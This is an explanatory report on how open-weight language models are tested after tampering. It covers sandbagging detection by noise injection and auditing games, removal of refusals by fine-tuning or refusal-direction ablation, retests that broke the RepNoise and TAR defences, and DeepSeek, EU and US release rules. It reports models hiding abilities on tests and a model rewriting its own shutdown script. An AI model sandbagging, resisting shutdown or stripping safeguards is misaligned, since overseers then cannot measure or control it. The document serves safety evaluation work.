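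Fine-tuning fell short when the examples were often wrong or when the model could not imitate them well, and more examples did not help. This is a problem for dangerous-capability tests because testers may have no correct answers to train a model on if it knows more than they do.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a contest about sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse on a test than one could. One team built models that hid abilities, and a team of auditors had to identify which models did this. The auditors classified only one of five models correctly at first, and two of five after they were allowed to train the models. Training on a single correct example of the right task fully recovered the ability of every sandbagging model, but the auditors struggled to interpret the improvement because training can also raise the score of a model that has hidden nothing.

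Noise injection doesn't require correct examples. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) added random numbers to a model's weights. This usually makes an ordinary model perform worse. In a sandbagging model, the noise may disrupt the underperformance before it destroys the underlying ability, so the score goes up.

The researchers divided each model's best score under noise by its original score. This ratio ranged from 1.00 to 1.14 for ordinary models and from 1.18 to 10.29 for sandbagging models. A simple classifier using only the ratio was right 96% of the time on models left out of its training. Models became incoherent above a certain level of noise, so testers have to try a range of levels.

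Tice and colleagues also tested Mistral Large without telling it to underperform. The model read a note in its files implying that it would not be released if it did too well at arithmetic. It solved about 67% of 30 maths problems, while two versions with added noise solved all 30. This is the most realistic case in the study, but it is a single case with few problems.

A high ratio can show that a model is hiding something, but not how much. For example, a rise from 5% to 15% gives a ratio of 3, even if the true score is 60%. Ordinary models also have ratios slightly above 1, which suggests that part of any rise is due to chance.

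### Where noise and fine-tuning fell short

*Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) tested a method closer to pruning. Attention heads are components that move information between tokens. The researchers measured which heads tend to vary together, once when a model answered honestly and once when it was sandbagging. They then switched off the heads whose links to their usual group had weakened most. In four models of 20 to 70 billion parameters, this recovered more ability than switching off random heads, and it lowered accuracy when the models answered honestly by at most 1.25 points.

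In a stronger version, they trained a small adjustment to each selected head. The table compares this with other methods on two versions of a Mistral model, "base" and "instruct", whose makers hid abilities using either a password or circuit breaking. All figures are accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Password, base | Password, instruct | Circuit breaking, base | Circuit breaking, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
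| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Supplying the start of the answer | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Noise in the weights | 15.6 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Fine-tuning a small added set of weights | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Trained adjustment of selected heads | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

Niyigaba and colleagues emphasise that their adjustment recovered far more ability from the password-locked models than fine-tuning did. But a prompt with five examples did about as well or better without changing any weights. Full fine-tuning of the instruct model fell at least 33 points short of what an ordinary prompt could recover.

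The difference from Greenblatt and colleagues' results is probably due to the amount of training data. Niyigaba and colleagues used small numbers of examples, such as four or sixteen, whereas the earlier study had needed a few hundred for multiple-choice questions. Small training sets also made the results erratic. In another of their experiments, full fine-tuning of Qwen3-32B on school science questions averaged 77%, with a standard deviation of 32 points across five runs, so a tester who ran it once could easily have recorded a failure. Testers should therefore report the best run as well as the average.

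Noise did even worse here than fine-tuning. The scores were near zero, far below chance on a four-option test, which suggests that the altered models were not producing usable answers. The scores do not show that the models lacked the knowledge, because other methods recovered more than half the answers from one of the same models.

These artificial cases may not resemble abilities that training has suppressed by accident. The testers also knew that something was hidden, and in the prompted experiments they had themselves written the instruction to underperform. The cases are most useful for checking a testing method. A developer could password-lock a copy of its own model and see whether its fine-tuning procedure recovers the known score. If it doesn't, a low score from the same procedure on the real model is weak evidence of safety.

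### Choosing a method and paying for it

Steering has an advantage over fine-tuning when a model's defences are designed specifically to resist fine-tuning. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) found that such defences still often failed when someone removed the model's refusal direction. Steering and pruning are also useful when testers have no correct answers to train on. For example, finding a refusal direction requires only lists of harmful and harmless requests.

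Fine-tuning is the better choice when a developer has tried to erase knowledge, as the unlearning experiments show. It is also the only one of the three methods that can readily teach a model something new. Subtracting a direction or deleting weights can only uncover abilities the model already has, so neither method can show what further training in a dangerous field would add.

Che and colleagues compared how much compute the attacks used by counting each one's forward passes, which produce outputs, and backward passes, which calculate gradients.

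| Attack | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt search using gradients | 2,560–25,600 | 10–50 |
| Other automated prompt searches | 630–1,920 | 0 |
| Disturbing activations | 600 | 600 |
| Pruning | 224 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning | 1–16 | 1–16 |

The passes handle different amounts of text, so the counts only roughly measure computation. They still show that tampering generally took less computation than searching for a prompt, even though it recovered more.

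Arditi and colleagues put the cost of removing refusals from a 70-billion-parameter model at under $5. If cost rose in proportion to size, doing the same to a model as large as Inkling would cost about $70. That figure is probably too low for a careful job on a current model, since removing GLM-5.3's safeguards reportedly cost a few thousand dollars.

Noise injection needs no training, but Tice and colleagues tried about 100 noise levels five times each, which means running the whole test about 500 times. That is practical for short multiple-choice questions but would be impractical for a hacking test like ExploitGym, whose 869 tasks can each take up to six hours. With steering, a developer that already tests its released model for dangerous abilities would mainly need to run the same tests a second time.

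## How results change with the attack chosen

A fine-tuning test run in good faith can make a model look much safer than it is. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, reran the tests behind two published defences and broke both, in some cases just by repeating the same attack with the training examples in a different order. In 2026, researchers tested 21 models, trying dozens of settings for most of their attacks, and for each model found at least one attack that worked. Tests can also make a model look less safe than it is, because an altered model may answer every harmful request but give bad answers.

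### Two defences that failed a retest

Qi and colleagues first published their study in December 2024, when several teams were claiming to have built safeguards that survive fine-tuning, and retested two of them. Representation noising (RepNoise) trains a model so that its activations on harmful questions resemble random noise. Its developers reported that the model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Tamper attack resistance (TAR) simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the model so that they fail. According to Qi and colleagues, TAR's developers claimed that it resisted up to 5,000 training steps and tested it against 28 attacks. A revised version of the developers' paper, *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024), claims resistance to hundreds of steps and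 describes up to 26 attacks.

Both teams had stated which attacks their defence should withstand, and Qi and colleagues mostly kept within those limits. They used the teams' released models and started from the teams' own code. The defences therefore failed against the kind of attack they were built to withstand.

The order of the training examples mattered most for RepNoise. Fine-tuning programs usually shuffle the examples into an order set by a number called the random seed. The RepNoise code had shuffling switched off, so every run gave the same result. Qi and colleagues switched it on and ran each attack five times at each of three learning rates, which control how much each training step changes the weights. At two of those rates, the most successful run left the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended one. The original scores fell within the range of the new runs, so the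 developers had reported a real result from an attack that happened to work poorly.

The training code also affected the results. The RepNoise code trained the model to predict filler tokens as well as answers, which weakened the attack. When Qi and colleagues switched to a widely used training program, the attack succeeded more consistently. They also found that about three-quarters of the test questions had appeared in the defence's training data, which gave it an advantage on its own test.

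TAR's resistance depended on how fine-tuning began. The first few steps changed the weights by very large amounts, which seemed to damage the model before it could relearn anything. A gentler start avoided the damage and recovered most of the suppressed knowledge with about the same compute. Qi and colleagues suspect that TAR worked mainly by making fine-tuning unstable, a problem that experienced model trainers know how to address.

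The first public version of TAR got different results under different prompt formats and scoring methods, with no change to its weights. On WMDP-Bio, the multiple-choice test of biology knowledge, it scored about 25%, the same as guessing, under the standard method, which checks only which of the letters A to D the model ranks highest as its next token. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions in the model's usual chat format and extracted the answers from its full replies, its score rose above 45%.

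TAR's developers then released a second version without this weakness, but it often produced nonsense when asked harmless biology questions. It solved 4.8% of a set of school maths problems, compared with 74.4% for the undefended model, and complied with more harmful requests on general subjects than the undefended model did. The WMDP-Bio score alone would not have shown these problems.

The RepNoise defence largely stopped working after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. A model protected with TAR, another defence, recovered its biology score after training on text covering knowledge that TAR's developers had meant it to keep. Such training could not have taught the models the knowledge that the defences were supposed to remove, so the models must have retained it.

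Retests in 2026 by Kuo and colleagues and in *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* also found that safeguards designed to resist fine-tuning often failed against attacks that needed fewer resources and no training.

Qi and colleagues accept that these defences may still make attacks harder in some cases, and they compare an appropriate claim about a defence to the rating on a safe. A TL-15 rating means that the safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A developer could make a similarly limited claim about a model, provided it had tested the model against the attacks it named.

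### One run or the worst run

For TAR, the accuracy a developer reports depends heavily on which run it chooses. Each attack in the table fine-tuned the defended model for 1,000 steps on biology text. Attacks A and B differ in how many examples the model processed at each step, and C is like B but with a slightly more gradual start. The figures are WMDP-Bio accuracy.

| Attack | Result in the original paper | Highest of five runs by Qi and colleagues |
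|---|---|---|
| A | About 25% | Over 60% |
| B | About 45% | Over 60% |
| C | About 25% | Over 60% |

Guessing scores 25%, and the model scored about 71% before its developers added TAR. A developer who reported only the original result for attack A would conclude that 1,000 steps of fine-tuning had recovered none of the suppressed knowledge. With the highest of the five runs, the recovered share is at least

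(60 − 25) ÷ (71 − 25) = 76%.

On that evidence, the developer should assume that an attacker will recover most of the knowledge, and should decide whether to release the model as if the defence did not exist. Measurement error cannot explain the difference between the two results, because WMDP-Bio has 1,273 questions and the standard error of a score is therefore less than 1.5 points.

If an attack succeeds with 40% of random seeds, a single run will miss the problem 60% of the time, but five independent runs will all miss it only about 8% of the time. The worst result from several runs is the right figure for deliberate misuse, while the average is more useful for estimating how often ordinary customers would damage the safeguards by accident.

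Averaging over different attacks can be misleading too. The original TAR paper reported the mean over 28 attacks, 20 of which used the same kind of fine-tuning on the same dataset with different settings. Two of the 28 trained only a small set of added weights, and these two largely broke the defence. Suppose that 26 attacks had left the model's score at 25% and the other two had raised it to 65%. The average would be just under 28%, which would make the defence look successful even though anyone could use one of the two attacks that worked. Adding more weak attacks would lower the average further without making the model safer.

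### How the safety gap changes with size

The choice of method matters even when each method works as intended. Dombrowski and colleagues used their Safety Gap Toolkit on Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion. They removed the safeguards by fine-tuning on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers and, separately, by ablating the refusal direction. They measured compliance with 283 questions about biological weapons, which they wrote with the help of a language model, and biology knowledge with WMDP-Bio.

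In the table, effective dangerous capability in biology is each Llama model's published compliance rate multiplied by its published accuracy score. The last column is the difference between the second and third.

| Parameters | As released | After fine-tuning on 51 examples | After removing the refusal direction | Safety gap with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1% | 33% | 38% | 32 points |
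| 3 billion | 2% | 47% | 56% | 45 points |
| 8 billion | 0% | 53% | 73% | 53 points |
| 70 billion (Llama 3.3) | 15% | 64% | 81% | 49 points |
| 405 billion | 3% | 68% | Not tested | 65 points |

The gap roughly doubled between the smallest and largest models, mainly because larger models know more and comply more fully once their refusals are removed. But the 70-billion-parameter model had a smaller gap than the 8-billion one because its released version already complied with 18% of the dangerous requests, even though it was the more capable of the two after fine-tuning. The score after removing refusals is therefore a better guide to danger than the gap, which is zero for a model that never refuses, however dangerous it is.

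The smallest Qwen model has a negative gap of about 15 points. The released version complied with 74% of the dangerous biology requests, and fine-tuning lowered both its compliance and its accuracy.

For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a developer who tested only fine-tuning would have reported 53% instead of 73%. Removing the refusal direction did better than fine-tuning on all four Llama models in the table for which Dombrowski and colleagues tried both methods. They could not produce a good version of the 405-billion-parameter model this way, so its 68% may well be too low. But the method failed completely on the smallest Qwen model, and the two methods gave almost identical results on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, so a developer cannot know in advance which one will reveal more.

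Harmless fine-tuning data could have nearly the same effect as harmful data. The toolkit includes 50 safe examples from a collection in which many of the answers explicitly refuse a harmful request. Training on them raised the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's compliance from about 0% to 74%, compared with 73% after training on the harmful examples.

These figures come from two older model families, and the method is rough. It measures accuracy on harmless questions, so the product overstates the danger if a model is less accurate on the dangerous questions it agrees to answer. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

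### TamperBench's search for the worst setting

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried to make tests comparable by running the same attacks on many models and tuning most of the attacks to each model. Their main experiment covers 21 models with up to 8 billion parameters from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral families. Five of these are versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct that other researchers had trained with defences such as TAR and circuit breaking.

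The researchers used nine attacks:

- Two fine-tune the model on harmless text from books, to imitate accidental damage.
- Three fine-tune it on harmful questions and answers, one of them in French.
- Three use "jailbreak-tuning", in which the harmful training examples also contain a jailbreak phrase that the model learns to obey.
- One leaves the weights alone and optimises the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model.

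The nine attacks did not include pruning or removing the refusal direction. Dombrowski and colleagues' results suggest that removing the refusal direction would have been worth adding.

For each of the eight fine-tuning attacks, a program ran 40 trials per model, varying settings such as learning rate, training length and prompt format, and used earlier results to choose what to try next. The total was 6,720 trials across the 21 models. The ninth attack took seven to eight times as much compute, so the researchers ran it with one published setting.

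They scored harmfulness with StrongREJECT, in which a language model grades answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for whether they comply and how specific and convincing they are. They measured general ability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in 14 subjects. From the 40 trials they chose the one with the highest harmfulness score, H, that kept at least 90% of the model's original ability, U₀:

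maximise H, subject to U ≥ 0.9 × U₀.

Every model's harmfulness score rose above 0.74 under at least one attack. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. One form of jailbreak-tuning was the most effective attack on 14 of the 21 models and averaged 0.84, but ordinary harmful fine-tuning averaged 0.81 or 0.82. Once the researchers had tuned the settings, the choice among the strongest fine-tuning attacks made little difference.

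How effective a defence appeared depended heavily on the strength of the attack. Hossain and colleagues tuned the settings of a defence called Booster on Qwen3-8B to resist a weakened attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. Booster cut the harmfulness score under that attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full-strength attack, the score was at least 0.82 with every defence tuned this way. A developer could therefore truthfully describe the same defended model as nearly immune to fine-tuning or almost unprotected, depending on which attack it reported.

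The public TAR model lowered the worst harmfulness score by 0.12 but scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 45% without the defence. Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven defences and applied each to three models, and none withstood all the attacks while preserving general ability. Some of these results may understate how well the defences work, because the researchers mostly used the default settings from the original papers. For RSN-Tune, they found no benefit against harmless fine-tuning even with the original code.

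The University of Waterloo's press release *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* overstates the study's reach, because the 21 models are far smaller than the leading open-weight models, which have hundreds of billions of parameters or more. But preliminary tests on two larger models give no sign that size protects them. Harmful fine-tuning brought Qwen3-32B to 0.86 and Llama 3 70B Instruct to 0.93, both higher than the 8-billion-parameter versions under the same attack.

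Even this search did not find the worst case. In a separate experiment on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, increasing the harmful training set from 64 to 3,000 examples raised the highest score from about 0.63 to about 0.70. The scores also depend on the grader. Averaged over the malicious attacks, Qwen3-4B scored 0.76 with the main grader and 0.62 with a smaller model trained to imitate it. If a developer had set a limit of 0.70, its decision about this model would have depended on the grader.

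### Willing to answer but unable to help

Fine-tuning and crude pruning can both increase a model's compliance, meaning how readily it answers harmful requests, while reducing its capability, meaning how much its answers would help someone. A test that measures only compliance may therefore rank a broken model as the most dangerous.

In *Illusory Safety* (2025), Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues at FAR.AI used jailbreak-tuning on an open-weight 70-billion-parameter Llama trained to imitate DeepSeek R1, and on three closed models that customers could fine-tune through an API. Before training, the models refused almost everything, and none scored above 6% for harmfulness on StrongREJECT. Afterwards, all four scored above 80%.

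In another run, the DeepSeek model scored over 93% and refused only 1.7% of requests, making it the most dangerous version by those measures. But when Murphy and colleagues read its answers, they found that it had stopped reasoning altogether and that its responses were much worse. They highlighted a lower-scoring version instead, after checking that it typically gave detailed answers and sometimes still reasoned.

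Automatic graders are unreliable when a poor answer sounds specific and confident. Murphy and colleagues describe an automated jailbreak that turned a request for help obtaining prescription amphetamines into a vague question about a fictional character. The grader gave the answer a high harmfulness score, though it would have been little use to the person asking.

Searching for the highest harmfulness score compounds grading errors, because the search favours models that the grader overrates. When Hossain and colleagues removed their limit on lost ability, the version of Qwen3-8B rated most harmful got 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59% for the original model. Random guessing gets about 10%. The limit requires a model to keep 90% of its original score, or at least 53% here, so it would have excluded this version.

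General ability is only a partial check on dangerous ability. Hossain and colleagues measured how attacks changed scores on several tests, and found no correlation between the changes on MMLU-Pro and those on LAB-Bench, a test of biology research skills. An altered model could therefore pass the 90% rule whether or not it kept the skills that matter for a biological attack. A developer worried about biology or hacking should choose the worst-case attack setting by its score on a test of that ability, after checking that the model no longer refuses.

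Multiple-choice tests can also miss damage. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model in the study by Dombrowski and colleagues scored 73% on WMDP-Bio both before and after fine-tuning on the 51 harmful examples, but the rated quality of its written answers to harmless trivia questions fell from 93% to 70%. Removing the refusal direction instead left the quality at 92%. That method's higher danger score in the table above therefore probably understates its advantage.

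Low capability can look like a strong safeguard. After the malicious attacks, the base version of Qwen3-0.6B had an average harmfulness score of 0.76, and the 8-billion-parameter version scored 0.84. The two refused about equally often, but the smaller model scored lower because its answers were vaguer and less convincing.

### What a report should state, and what it can withhold

Repeating a test requires more than the name of the attack. Qi and colleagues recommend repeating attacks with several seeds and reporting the worst result, using well-tested training code, stating exactly which attacks a safety claim covers, and checking for side effects on other tests. The table extends these recommendations to model releases and suggests who should see each detail.

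| Detail | Why it matters | Who should get it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version, prompt format and method of scoring | Each can change the result without any further training | Everyone |
| Kind of alteration, amount of data and length of training | They determine how strong the attack was | Everyone |
| Number of trials and seeds, and the rule for choosing the reported one | A single run can miss a successful attack | Everyone |
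| Worst and average scores, with refusal rates and general ability | They distinguish a safe model from a broken one | Everyone |
| Training code and exact settings | Outsiders need them to find mistakes | Everyone if the training only removes refusals, otherwise trusted reviewers |
| Harmful training data, harmful answers and altered weights | They allow a full check of the result | Trusted reviewers, if anyone |

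The case for withholding is strongest for the last row. A developer that published its altered weights would save attackers the work of making their own. Expert examples from a dangerous field could be even more valuable to attackers, who could also use them to train later models. Murphy and colleagues censored the dangerous details in the answers they published and offered demonstrations only to researchers, journalists and other professionals. Dombrowski and colleagues published their questions about weapons without answers.

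Keeping the method for removing refusals secret protects much less than keeping the settings for adding dangerous abilities secret. The Safety Gap Toolkit and TamperBench are both public, so an attacker can remove refusals without the developer's settings. Finding good settings for adding dangerous abilities may take many expensive experiments.

Withholding code and data can also hide mistakes. Qi and colleagues found the faulty training code and the overlap between training and test questions because the RepNoise team had published its model and code. If the team had published only its scores, outsiders could not have discovered that the attack was weak. When a developer has good reason to withhold its code or data, independent reviewers should be able to inspect them and rerun the attack with new seeds. The developer could also publish the full attack procedure for a harmless subject, such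 as an obscure area of medicine, so that anyone could check how well the procedure recovers knowledge that a model is known to have.

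## What release policies and the EU code ask developers to test

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risks, including the conditions for releasing a model's weights. The company will test every model it releases this way without the filters that protect its own service, but published accounts of the policy mention no tests of fine-tuned, steered or pruned versions. Concordia AI and Z.ai recommend such tests in their non-binding November framework. Companies that signed the EU's code of practice are closer to being required to fine-tune their models as part of testing before release, though they must give the full results to a regulator and only a summary to the public.

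### DeepSeek's three tiers

DeepSeek offers its models through its website and API, and as downloadable weights. A model now needs separate approval for each channel, so approval for the website does not automatically extend to download, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, attributes the separate approvals to the company's weaker control over published weights.

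The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, which includes a model copying itself or resisting changes to its goals. In each area, DeepSeek's evaluators must determine what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in that channel reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

DeepSeek then compares the model with the strongest open-weight model and with the leading closed models available through an API. The result puts the model in one of three tiers for each risk area. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) gives the fullest account of the conditions.

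| Tier | Position in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Red-line analysis, strict safeguards, a completed test without service filters, consideration of a staged release, and approval by DeepSeek's ethics committee |
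| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | No release unless a red-line analysis finds a safety margin, which DeepSeek documents internally, and the committee approves |

DeepSeek ranks each area separately, so a model with unremarkable overall scores can still face the strictest conditions because of its hacking ability alone. In April, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. A model that far behind would probably avoid L3 in most areas, but its overall lag does not determine its tier in any particular area.

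The comparison models also change over time. If a rival publishes stronger weights, a model rated L2 in June could be rated L1 by December without becoming any safer. According to 程, DeepSeek partly guards against this by recording both the risk each release adds by itself and how much it adds to the accumulated total.

The safety margin at L3 is the distance between a red line, meaning an unacceptable level of risk, and the risk that remains after safeguards:

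margin = red line − remaining risk.

ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numbers and does not promise to publish the full analysis, so outsiders won't know how large a margin DeepSeek considers sufficient. The margin also has to cover whatever the testers missed, and an error as large as the one Qi and colleagues found in the tests of TAR could use up even a large one.

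### Testing without filters leaves the refusals in place

*DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (赵, 2026) describes the "guardrail-free" evaluation as a second round of tests with the service's protections switched off, to approximate the model outsiders would have once they obtain the weights. The evaluation applies to every model that DeepSeek plans to release openly, and L2 models cannot be released openly until it is complete.

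This is a sensible minimum. DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI to assess an updated V4 Pro, and Concordia published its assessment in November. According to ChinaTechNews, the model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without DeepSeek's filters and 12% with them. Testing only the hosted service, with its filters on, would have hidden most of that behaviour from anyone planning to download the model.

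But switching off a filter does not alter the model, so the evaluation covers only the unmodified model (S0). The accounts of DeepSeek's policy do not mention tests with the refusals removed (S1) or after further training (S2), although the full policy may.

Two of the policy's provisions are hard to carry out without tampering tests. DeepSeek's evaluators must judge whether the safeguards in each channel are good enough, and for downloadable weights the main safeguards are those inside the model. For L2 models, DeepSeek must also prioritize safeguards that stay effective after release, and it can't know which ones do unless it tries to remove them.

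The choice of test can also change a model's tier. In the invented example near the start, the new model with its refusals removed scored below the best open rival, which would make it L1. After further training, it scored above the rival, which would make it at least L2 and send it to the ethics committee.

### What DeepSeek reported for R1 and V4

DeepSeek has published little about safety tests until now. Casper and colleagues found no mention of tampering tests in the documents for R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek released in January 2025. A later version of the R1 paper, which *Nature* published that September, compared the model's safety with and without DeepSeek's external risk controls, so the idea behind the guardrail-free evaluation is not new to the company. Tse and colleagues cite the same paper's warning that fine-tuning can further weaken a model's protections, a risk the paper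 did not measure.

According to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*, DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025, apparently without any prior safety tests. DeepSeek's V4 model card (2026) describes the architecture, licence, intended uses and training data, but contains no safety evaluation. Its passage on data filtering discusses personal information but does not mention dangerous knowledge. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* gave failing grades to DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral.

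Every new model card must now state that DeepSeek has evaluated the model under the policy. According to 程, the statement must name the risk areas covered, summarise the results, including those of outside evaluators, and give the reasons for release. The V4 card would not meet this requirement. A future card could meet it with very little detail, because a summary need not include refusal rates, scores or attack methods.

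DeepSeek's policy is also self-imposed. Its ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and from teams that include safety, legal, model development and product. The committee may invite outside experts, but DeepSeek requires only that its safety evaluators be organisationally independent of the teams that manage releases. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026) reports that if the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous capability. None of the accounts mentions a duty to send results to a government.

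### The framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai

Tse and colleagues go much further on testing. They call worst-case evaluations under adversarial fine-tuning "a necessary step for open-weight release" and want auditors to have full access to the weights and internal states. They say developers should judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced group could extract from it, and that the analysis of its safeguards should cover fine-tuning, steering, model editing, pruning, quantization, distillation (training another model on its outputs), merging and the insertion of backdoors.

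The framework sorts releases into green, yellow and red zones. A model belongs in the green zone, which permits full release, only if the risk is broadly acceptable for both the original and likely modified versions, including "uncensored" and maliciously fine-tuned ones. A developer that has tested only the original cannot show that the model meets this standard. The framework calls for a restricted or staged release of yellow-zone models and for stopping red-zone releases until the developer re-evaluates the model.

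Developers should also retest the affected parts of a model after any material change to its training data, post-training, architecture, tools or mode of release. Z.ai, for example, greatly improved GLM-5.3's hacking ability by changing only its post-training.

The claim that simulated tampering gives "tighter upper bounds" is roughly true for people who only prompt the original model. In the main experiment by Che and colleagues, fine-tuning nearly always matched or beat the best prompts. For people who can alter the weights, the same score is only a lower bound. The framework is mainly concerned with this second group, so a developer that treated its fine-tuning result as a maximum would underestimate the risk it most needs to measure.

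The framework leaves out loss of control because Tse and colleagues see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. Concordia AI's own shutdown test of V4 Pro is a reason to reconsider that omission. It is one test of one model, but people who download a model run it without the provider's filters.

The framework recommends that developers publish detailed model cards, technical reports and evaluation data alongside the weights. It does not specify that they should publish tampering results, and it creates no channel for reporting those results to a regulator. Z.ai helped write the framework, and its next major release will show whether the company follows these recommendations.

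### The EU code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing. It presumes such risk when training took more than 10^25 computing operations. An open-source licence exempts a model from some documentation duties unless the model has systemic risk. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, offers developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Companies that don't sign it must show their compliance by other means.

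Signatories of the code's safety and security chapter commit to state-of-the-art elicitation, and the code suggests fine-tuning as one technique. Their testers have to match what realistic misusers of the model could achieve. Signatories also commit to checking whether safeguards hold up under adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaks, and to considering the release strategy when they choose safeguards.

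Anyone who downloads a model can fine-tune it, so a signatory probably could not meet these commitments for an open-weight model without a fine-tuning test. If skilled groups might train the model further in biology or hacking, a test that matches what realistic misusers could do would have to measure S2 as well as S1. The code does not list steering or pruning, and it sets no attacker budget or number of runs. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models, would have to decide whether a weak fine-tuning run counts as state of the art.

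*Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a sample company policy on METR's website, shows how a developer might write such commitments down. It provides for elicitation strong enough to avoid underestimating a model, reproducible methods and "appropriate safety margins", but lets the company decide how large the margins should be. A revised version from November 2025 has the same four main risk areas as the EU code: cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's four areas are almost identical, and the headings of its V4 model card closely follow the EU's documentation form. European rules may have influenced DeepSeek's documents even though the company was not among the first signatories.

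A signatory must give the AI Office a detailed report on each model by the time the model goes on the market, with a short extension in some circumstances. The report covers the evaluation results, how the testers elicited them, and why the company considers the risk acceptable, and includes random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from the tests.

The public gets much less information than the AI Office. Signatories publish a summary of the report only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove details that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. They can skip the summary for a model that is at least as safe as one they have already assessed. A company could therefore send the AI Office a complete study of malicious fine-tuning and tell the public only that its tests found acceptable risk.

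The first list of signatories, in August 2025, included Anthropic and six companies that have released open weights: OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, IBM, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. No major Chinese developer was on the list, so the code's detailed commitments did not cover the developers of many of the strongest open-weight models.

The computing threshold decides which models the Act's stricter duties cover. A common estimate of training compute is

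operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

V4 Pro uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token, so its pretraining would cross the EU threshold at about 34 trillion tokens. Large developers now often train on tens of trillions of tokens, so a model of this design is close to the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

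People who modify models mostly fall outside these duties. Tse and colleagues note that a modifier becomes the "provider" only after significantly changing a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines set an indicative threshold of a third of the original training compute. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so in practice the EU can expect only the original developer to test for it.

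### US law

No US federal law appears to require developers to test altered versions of open-weight models or to publish the results. CAISI has tested DeepSeek's and Z.ai's models, but neither company has to report anything as a result.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires more public disclosure than the EU code. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with over 10^26 operations must publish a safety framework. When they release a new model of that size, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and describe the role of outside evaluators. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office and send it summaries of risks from their internal use of models. The law does not specifically require tests on altered versions of a model. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December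 2025, sets broadly similar duties from 2027.

California's threshold is ten times the EU's. By the same estimate, V4 Pro would reach it only after training on about 340 trillion tokens. Many open-weight models activate a small share of their parameters for each token to reduce computation, so the law may miss some of the most capable models people can download.

The table separates the three duties in each text.

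| Text | Test altered versions | Tell a regulator | Tell the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's policy | Tests without service filters; no mention of altered weights in published accounts | No duty reported | Summary of results and reasons in the model card |
| Concordia AI and Z.ai's framework | Recommends adversarial fine-tuning and a wide range of other alterations | None | Recommends model cards, reports and evaluation data |
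| EU code, for signatories | Elicitation that matches realistic misusers; safeguards tested under attacks such as fine-tuning | Full model report to the AI Office | Summary where necessary, with sensitive details removed |
| California's SB 53 | No specific duty | Critical incidents and risks from internal use | Safety framework and summaries of risk assessments |

### Should publication be compulsory?

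When disclosure is voluntary, readers cannot tell whether a developer that publishes no result ran no test or withheld a result it disliked. Requiring publication would remove this uncertainty only if testing were also required. Otherwise, a developer could avoid an embarrassing disclosure by never measuring S1. Even with both requirements, a developer could run a weak attack, so the rule would also have to set a minimum strength for the test.

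Reporting only to a regulator has advantages. The AI Office can see details that would be unsafe to publish, ask for more, and use the Act's powers to fine a company. But a software maintainer deciding how quickly to fix a flaw, or a hospital choosing which model to run, doesn't see what the Office receives. Outside researchers, such as Qi and colleagues, also catch errors that a small official team might miss.

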